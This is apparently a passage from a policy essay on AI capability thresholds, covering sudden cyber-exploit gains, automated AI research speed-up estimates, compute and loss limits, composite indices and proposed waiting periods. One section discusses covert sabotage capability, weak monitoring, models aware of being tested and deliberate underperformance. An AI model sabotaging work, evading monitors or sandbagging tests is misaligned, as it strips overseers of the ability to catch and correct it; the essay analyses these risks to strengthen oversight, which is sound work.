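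The skill also appeared suddenly. Anthropic tested whether models could turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Opus 4.6 was already good at finding flaws, one of the two main skills, but could rarely exploit them. A forecast that extended its near-zero success rate by a few months would have been far too low.

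OpenAI had a similar experience in August. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that tests over the previous few days had shown significant advances in coding and cybersecurity in a forthcoming model, Astra. Based on these tests and experts' assessments, OpenAI concluded that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". The two abilities may have improved together because one depends on the other, but OpenAI could also have trained for them separately.

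OpenAI's threshold worked here because it made the company consider cyber risk before release. Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, so its thresholds didn't cover the most important new danger of the spring, and the company limited access through a separate decision. That worked in this case, but outsiders can't hold a developer accountable for failing to make a judgement it never promised to make.

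A model can change the balance between attackers and defenders without running a whole attack alone. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports an assessment by the security company Palo Alto Networks, which had early access to several leading models. The company found that three weeks of analysis with the models matched a year of manual penetration testing, in which specialists attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. In some cases, the models combined several flaws that each had a low severity rating. Palo Alto Networks sells protection against such attacks, so it benefits if the threat looks large. Even so, doing one part of the job about 17 times faster would matter to attackers who can do the rest themselves.

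A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it can automate either whole attacks or the discovery and use of important flaws. If the definition required both, a model with only the second ability would fall below the threshold.

### AI research: replacing researchers or speeding up progress

Anthropic's earlier threshold for AI research was the ability to fully replace an entry-level remote researcher. By February 2026, models had saturated the company's autonomy tests, so its case depended more on whether staff thought a model could do this. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the February risk report relied substantially on nonpublic evidence, including internal research tests and a survey of how employees used the model.

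METR (2026) found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. The survey was too small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected to the argument's structure, because AI could greatly speed up research before it automated the whole job. METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

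Uneven abilities make the objection about structure much more serious. Suppose a model does 90% of a research team's work ten times faster and can't help with the other 10%. The work then takes 0.09 + 0.10 = 0.19 of the original time, so the team is about 5.3 times faster. The model still can't replace a single researcher, because every researcher does some of the work it can't do, so a test based on replacement would not detect the speedup.

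Mythos 5 had that kind of profile. In June 2026, METR (2026) gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks, and it solved some that no public model METR had previously evaluated could solve. On a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. METR judged that it probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks. That judgement concerns whether the model could replace researchers, and reveals little about how much faster they work with its help.

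Anthropic's current policy has a criterion for each question. A model meets the threshold if it could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic's models also meet it if AI capabilities are improving at twice both the rate expected without significant help from AI and the fastest extended rate seen without such help, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Because automation only has to be a plausible cause, the models would meet this second criterion even if another explanation, such as the late arrival of large-scale reinforcement learning, remained possible.

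### What a doubling means

Doubling the rate of progress is a bigger step than it sounds. Anthropic's policy gives the example of a baseline year in which computing power grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain overall. Twice that rate means two years of progress in one, or 9 × 9 = 81. If computing power still grows only threefold, algorithms have to supply the remaining factor *A*:

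$$3A = 81 \quad\Rightarrow\quad A = 27 = 3^3$$

That is three years of progress in algorithms in one year. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much more research labour such a speed-up would take. Researchers need computing power for experiments as well as their own labour. If the two matter equally, research speed rises with the square root of labour, so tripling the speed takes 3² = 9 times as much labour. Cotra allows for a smaller speed-up in algorithms and puts the range at four to nine times. She then raises the estimate to about ten times, because new ideas get harder to find as research moves faster.

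This model is very simple, and Cotra stresses that the result is uncertain. The result roughly matches informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who put their own speed-up at about 12 times. If either figure is close, the criterion for faster progress is met only after AI has transformed researchers' daily work. It still has an advantage over the criterion for replacement, because it would include those gains even if models never learned to do the last tenth of the job.

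OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High when its help is equivalent to giving every researcher a good engineering assistant, which could happen well before the pace of progress doubled. Critical can apply when AI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. High therefore gives an earlier warning than Anthropic's criterion, and Critical a much later one.

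### A threshold at 2.0 and an estimate of 1.97

In its public August report, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version that METR read, which gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

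In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July had been low, and found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Cotra quotes Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing, which says that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra interprets METR's evidence to mean that Anthropic has already crossed it.

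The disagreement is smaller than it looks. METR's later estimate was 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. A rough calculation from those numbers gives a chance of somewhere between 35% and 55% that the true figure is at least two, which doesn't support a confident yes or no. Mowshowitz reports that the estimates moved over a few weeks from at least 1.5 in the documentation for Opus 5.5 to about 1.7 for a later Haiku model and then 1.9. A developer that waits for a clear result above two will respond months after the threshold was most likely crossed.

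Outsiders can do little to settle the matter because Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

METR's estimate could also lead to a false alarm, because it covers only clearly defined tasks. But a doubling confined to checkable tasks could still be dangerous. It is easy to check whether an attack on software works, and Mythos Preview showed how quickly the ability to produce such attacks can grow.

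In its policy, Anthropic names energy, robotics and weapons development alongside AI as fields where automated research could disrupt international security. For now, its evaluations cover only AI research, which it says "likely plays to AI systems' current strengths" and is easier to assess. Starting with the field where AI is strongest makes sense if that field will reach the danger level first. But the results can't rule out danger in a field where useful automation needs different skills.

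### In defence of domain thresholds

The best reason to keep separate thresholds is that capabilities improve unevenly. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's scores rose sharply in reverse engineering, a skill used in hacking, but hardly at all in the life sciences. A developer that tracked each danger separately would have increased its cyber safeguards and seen little new reason for alarm in biology. If it had tracked only general progress, it would have had no basis for treating the two differently.

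A domain threshold is also defined directly in terms of harm, such as whether a model can help someone with a science degree make a weapon. Experts can investigate that question, and governments can understand it. Developers can correct a poor test without changing the question, as Active Site did in its trial by replacing written answers with laboratory work.

Early triggers can be deliberate, too. Suppose that an unnecessary safeguard costs *F*, a missed danger costs *M*, and *p* is the probability that the danger is real. Applying the safeguard is worthwhile when

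$$pM > (1-p)F, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

If a miss would cost 50 times as much as a false alarm, the developer should act once *p* exceeds 1/51, or about 2%. At exactly that probability, 50 out of 51 triggers would turn out to be false alarms, and the decision would still be right. The biology safeguards of 2025 therefore can't be called a mistake merely because novices later did poorly in the laboratory. (The cost of a catastrophe is of course much harder to estimate than this makes it look, and a ratio of 50 may be far too low.)

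This defence works only for dangers that have a threshold. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI's framework applies only to named threats that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. It therefore leaves out harms that build up slowly or are hard to measure. OpenAI keeps a list of research areas for which it is still developing threat models, such as long-range autonomy and deliberate underperformance on tests, but the list helps only with dangers someone has already thought of. To catch others, a developer would need to test each new model broadly, including in fields where it did no targeted training, and promise to act on unexpected results.

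The defence also assumes that false alarms do little harm. Legitimate biologists and security researchers bear much of the burden when a model refuses their requests, and staff may stop taking a threshold seriously if it keeps triggering without visible danger. Developers can limit both problems by matching the safeguard to the evidence. Anthropic already does some of this by exempting trusted users from its screening programs.

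### When safety depends on what a model can't do

Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI poses a harder problem because the company must consider what a model could do without being noticed. The *Risk Report* (2026) first argues that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to carry out harmful actions undetected. It also makes claims about how likely the models are to be misaligned and how well monitoring and other safeguards would limit the harm.

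Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which METR published in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to safeguards or alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

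METR's review was fairly light, based only on the internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto its publication. The company made no redactions, and METR didn't change its conclusions. A deeper investigation might have found stronger safeguards, or more problems. *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz's close reading of the same document, discusses an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources.

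An argument based on limited capabilities is sound while the limits last, and uneven progress makes it hard to know how long that will be. Suppose that a successful act of sabotage has five steps, that a model would manage four of them 90% of the time, and that it would manage the fifth only 5% of the time. Treating the steps as independent, its chance of completing all five is

$$0.9^4 \times 0.05 \approx 3.3\%$$

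If the next model also manages the fifth step 90% of the time, the chance of completing all five rises to 0.9<sup>5</sup> ≈ 59%, which is 18 times higher. The average success rate per step rises only from 73% to 90%, which would look like ordinary progress. These numbers are invented, but the jump in working Firefox attacks was larger and happened between models released two months apart.

The limits are also getting harder to verify. In June, METR found that its tasks couldn't establish an upper limit on the abilities of Mythos 5, one of the main models in the August report. METR's judgement that Mythos 5 was roughly in line with the existing trend relied partly on information from Anthropic. Hard software tasks don't test for covert sabotage, but both kinds of testing are difficult for the same reason, which is that it's easier to show that a model has a skill than that it lacks one. The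 *Risk Report* lists sudden changes with scale among the limitations of its analysis.

The timing of reviews matters for the same reason. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, which is longer than the interval between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Its policy requires extra analysis between reports when it releases a significantly more capable model or finds that an internal one poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research. For this analysis to work for uneven models, Anthropic would need to identify the few skills whose absence its safety argument depends on and test each new model for them before giving it wide internal access. It would also need safeguards that work even if a model has one of those skills, because the tests may miss it.

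## Rules and proposals: compute limits and composite indices as alternatives

A developer that relies on domain thresholds has to guess in advance which skills will be dangerous. Some laws and proposals avoid this by using a measure of the whole model, such as the computing power used to train it or its score on a composite index. A developer can't change these numbers much by training a model for a single test, but for the same reason, they may barely change when a model gains a single dangerous skill.

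### Counting training compute

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations (individual calculations). The developer must evaluate the model, reduce any systemic risks and report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10<sup>26</sup>. Developers above that threshold with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework, including their thresholds for judging whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act also uses 10<sup>26</sup>, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Anthropic's recent disclosures.

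Neither law treats its compute threshold as a direct measure of danger. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence about AI risks, since companies must disclose how they manage them and government bodies can check. The EU's threshold creates a presumption that a developer can contest. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its benchmark results, autonomy or number of users. Compute is useful for sorting models in this way because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and the choice of benchmarks doesn't affect it.

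Sorting models by training compute has begun to fail. In December 2026 Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong thread, says the count includes reinforcement learning and calls the news very bad for international agreements based on monitoring large computing clusters. A reader replied that "most" leaves room for the largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. If they did, SB 53 still covers Anthropic as a company, but its requirements for individual models don't apply to those below 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

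Kaplan's explanation is that better algorithms now account for most of the growth in capabilities. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a model that needs 10<sup>26</sup> operations today will need about 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> next year and 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> the year after. Since June, Anthropic has called for lowering the limit to 10<sup>25</sup>. At that rate of progress, models as capable as today's 10<sup>26</sup>-operation model would fall below the new limit in log<sub>3</sub> 10 ≈ 2.1 years.

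Targeted training can get under it much sooner. The 4-billion-parameter model that learned to read clocks three times as accurately as Gemini 3.1 Pro is a harmless example. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token of text. Even if such a model had trained on 36 trillion tokens, a generous assumption, the total would be

$$6 \times (4 \times 10^9) \times (3.6 \times 10^{13}) \approx 8.6 \times 10^{23}$$

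That is less than a tenth of the EU's compute limit and less than a hundredth of California's. A small model trained for a dangerous skill would be just as far below both limits. The hope is that dangerous skills need more general ability than reading a clock does. This is plausible for planning a whole attack, but less plausible for a single step of one.

The laws also differ on what to count. A recital to the EU's Act includes computing power spent generating synthetic training data. SB 53 covers the original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. Suppose a developer trains ten specialist models with 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations each, then spends 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> on a student that learns from all of them. No single model passes 10<sup>26</sup>, although the project has used 2.3 × 10<sup>26</sup>. Developers already train models this way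 for ordinary reasons, so they needn't be trying to evade the threshold.

A limit on the total computing power a company uses would close that gap. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose restricting the computing power that companies use to improve capabilities, wherever in the company they use it. They want a definition that holds up even if companies relabel their work, so they would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up progress. They exclude narrow product development, but add that counting it would make the rule easier to apply. This exception would cause the most trouble with targeted post-training. A company that trains a model on thousands of spreadsheet tasks is building a product, but it may also be teaching the model habits that help on all kinds of tasks. In any case, a compute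 limit would slow a company down but wouldn't help identify which of its models are dangerous.

### Kaplan's objections to a limit on pretraining loss

Pachocki, at OpenAI, has proposed that developers adopt "common limits" based on pretraining loss and other measurements rather than on the resources used in training. They would promise not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss sums up broad ability in one number and doesn't hit a ceiling as benchmarks do. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model might become dangerous.

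Kaplan thinks loss is an excellent research tool and a poor limit. It misses gains from reinforcement learning, as the figures that 机器之心 reproduces from Kaplan's post make clear. (The AECI is Anthropic's version of the ECI, and OpenAI's losses aren't comparable with Anthropic's.)

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
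| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which scored 12 points higher.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could make their loss look worse while giving up almost nothing. They could change how the learning rate falls at the end of training, add other objectives, or let the format of the test text drift from that of the training text. None of this has to weaken the finished model, and customers don't pay for a low loss. Kaplan argues that lowering an index score, by contrast, means either selling a worse product or lying, and auditors are more likely to catch a lie.

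The third objection, which matters most for uneven models, is that a developer that had reached the limit would put its effort into reinforcement learning on a smaller base model, which Kaplan considers riskier. Anthropic runs thousands of RL environments, and heavy training can magnify a mistake in the rewards of just one. Kaplan also compares four models that went through post-training together. In automated audits, where a lower score means less misaligned behaviour, the smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19, followed by Sonnet 5.5 at 3.10, Opus 5.5 at 2.79 and Fable 5.2 at 2.67. Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested. However, OpenAI has found that models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor.

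Even if Kaplan is wrong about misalignment, the shift in effort would be a problem because more of each model's ability would come from training in chosen fields. That would probably make capability profiles more uneven and domain tests harder to interpret.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three kinds of measurement after training: a composite index such as the ECI, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a record of how much AI speeds up AI research and how often people remain involved. Anthropic had already suggested some measures of the last kind in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers the share of AI research that AI performs, the oversight of agents and the allocation of computing power. These are harder to distort with practice questions than a benchmark is, but they concern only AI research, so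 a rapid gain in biology could leave all three of Anthropic's measures unchanged.

### What an index would catch and miss

Suppose that an index combines 20 benchmarks with equal weight. To keep the arithmetic simple, let each have a slope of 0.1 and a difficulty equal to the current model's capability, so that the current model scores 50% on all of them. If a new model's average score is *s̄*, its index rises by

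$$\Delta C = \frac{1}{0.1}\,\ln\frac{\bar{s}}{1-\bar{s}}$$

In one case, the new model has become far better at breaking into software. Its score on the only cybersecurity benchmark rises from 50% to 95%, and its other scores don't change. This raises the average to 52.25% and the index by 0.9 points, about three weeks of progress at the recent pace of 15 points a year.

In the other case, the model goes from 50% to 75% on 12 benchmarks of harmless skills such as chess puzzles, sheet music and clock faces. The average is 65% and the index rises by 6.2 points, which equals five months of progress. A rule that required new safeguards after a five-point rise would delay the release of this model but not of the one that is better at hacking.

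Giving the cybersecurity benchmark half the total weight would turn the 0.9 points into 9.7. But the index would then be mostly a cyber threshold, and its designers would have had to guess which skill mattered.

In spring 2026, Mythos Preview was far better than Opus 4.6 at attacking Firefox, yet outside estimates put it on the existing ECI trend. A trigger designed to detect departures from that trend would not have fired.

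Index scores are also imprecise. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154.0, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. At the recent pace, that interval covers more than five months of progress. A regulator with a limit of 155 couldn't have told whether the model exceeded it.

Kaplan is probably right that an index is harder to game than loss, but developers could still game one through targeted training. A developer close to a limit could stop training its model on competition mathematics, which few customers pay for, and lower its index score without losing many sales or having to hide anything from an auditor. Developers like to advertise high scores, which discourages this, but that incentive would weaken if a high score meant a delay.

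### When is a model "significantly more capable"?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026): risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators (outsiders with much the same access as employees), speed limits on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, summarises the last two. The speed limit would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using any "significantly more capable" frontier model to build the next one. Pacing would use capability thresholds to block the training or deployment of models whose safety and security hadn't improved to match.

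Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. The promise, quoted in Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), applies to "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities". During the wait, Anthropic can still use the model for safety and security work. The wait could grow longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

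Both phrases need a measure, and the choice makes a large difference. The public models that Anthropic has released since June 2026 had AECI scores of 169.9 (Fable 5), 174.6 (Fable 5.1), 177.4 (Opus 5.5) and 179.4 (Fable 5.2). If "significantly" meant five points above the previous model, none of the last three would have counted, although their steps of 4.7, 2.8 and 2.0 points total 9.5. If each model were instead compared with the last one that had gone through the waiting period, Opus 5.5 would count, at 7.5 points above Fable 5. If any advance counted, as Anthropic's wording suggests, a two-point step would count even though it could be noise.

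The comparison should also include unreleased models, because developers use those for research. Anthropic's strongest internal model scored 186.3 in November, 6.9 points above Fable 5.2.

Further training aimed at AI research could make an existing model much more useful for building its successor while barely changing its general score, as in the hacking example. No composite index would detect this. A rule about recursive self-improvement therefore still needs a domain threshold, based on a test of how useful the model is for AI research.

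Critics of Amodei's plan mostly object to the length of the wait. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the wait in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days, whereas Amodei had hoped for an extra year or two. The delays are short because research continues with the previous AI model, which is only slightly weaker. Häggström considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. These objections would apply even if everyone agreed on which models had to wait.

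### Lists of forbidden traits

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and also systems with any of a list of "precursor" traits. It has not become law. In November, the magazine Reason objected in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* that the ban would cover systems people already use.

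Uneven capabilities make it hard to define a legal limit by comparing AI systems with human experts. AlphaGo was better than any human at Go and harmless, but a rule against exceeding human experts "in a field" would have banned it, along with every good chess program. A rule that applied only to systems that exceeded experts in every field would exempt a model that was superhuman at hacking and biology but poor at managing people. Lawmakers could instead restrict systems with at least five of ten listed traits, but then a model's legal status would depend on how they had divided up its abilities. Counting mathematics as three traits instead of one could change whether the rule applied.

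A list does have one advantage over an index, because averaging can't hide a model's strength in a listed trait. It works best when the traits are few and clearly connected to harm, and several lawmakers have moved in that direction. Casar has called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a revised FRONTIER Act would make such self-improvement a category of catastrophic risk. California's government has proposed the power to cap it. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes the danger as a model that "can design its own successor without human input".

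A company could easily escape that definition if it were taken literally. It could have one person approve each of the model's decisions and claim that a human was still involved, even if AI had made research five times faster. A legal definition would have to be based on the size of the speed-up or how much the human contributes, and both are difficult to estimate even with a company's private data.

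### Combining triggers

A broad trigger can start an investigation, and domain tests can then determine which safeguards a model needs. SB 53 already works roughly this way, because its compute threshold determines which developers must set thresholds of their own. A composite index would be a natural replacement for the compute threshold now that so much progress comes from algorithms.

The main advantage is that a false alarm at the first stage costs only some testing. Suppose, as before, that missing a real danger would cost 50 times as much as an unnecessary safeguard, *F*. Suppose also that a full set of tests costs *F*/20 and would find the danger 80% of the time. Ignoring false alarms in the tests themselves, testing is worthwhile when the probability *p* of danger satisfies

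$$0.8\,p \times 50F > \frac{F}{20}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{1}{800}$$

Applying the safeguards without testing was worthwhile only above 1 in 51. The first trigger can therefore be very sensitive, so the index's imprecision matters much less.

But a sensitive index still wouldn't detect the model that had learned only to hack, since noise could move the index by more than 0.9 points. So the first stage also needs a short test in each dangerous field for every new model. Either a rise in the index or a jump on any short test should lead to full testing, because requiring both would miss the hacking model. If the index missed 40% of dangerous models and the short tests missed 30%, the two together would miss 12% if their failures were independent. They probably wouldn't be, because both would miss a skill that nobody thought to test.

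If a developer buys ten thousand cybersecurity tasks for training, the purchase could trigger a full cyber evaluation before anyone sees a score. But Anthropic says Mythos Preview learned to hack without explicit training, so purchases can't be the only trigger.

Some proposals tie safety checks to stages of a model's development and use instead of its scores. Amodei would require a risk assessment whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use, and California's recommendations include independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment. A developer can't avoid these checks by adjusting a score, but someone still has to define a frontier model. If the definition uses computing power or an index, it has the same weaknesses as those measures.

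Any published trigger gives developers a number to stay below. Keeping the test questions secret doesn't solve this, because a developer can still train a model on similar tasks or leave them out of its training. Secrecy also makes an official decision hard to challenge, since the developer can't inspect the evidence. A regulator could publish the standard of proof and a description of the harm it is worried about, and let an independent panel see the questions.

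Embedded evaluators could notice when a developer had designed its training to avoid a limit, because they would see the training as well as the scores. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting them, according to 机器之心. As long as the arrangement is voluntary, a company can narrow an evaluator's access just when a model nears a threshold, which is a good argument for Amodei's proposal to require that access by law.
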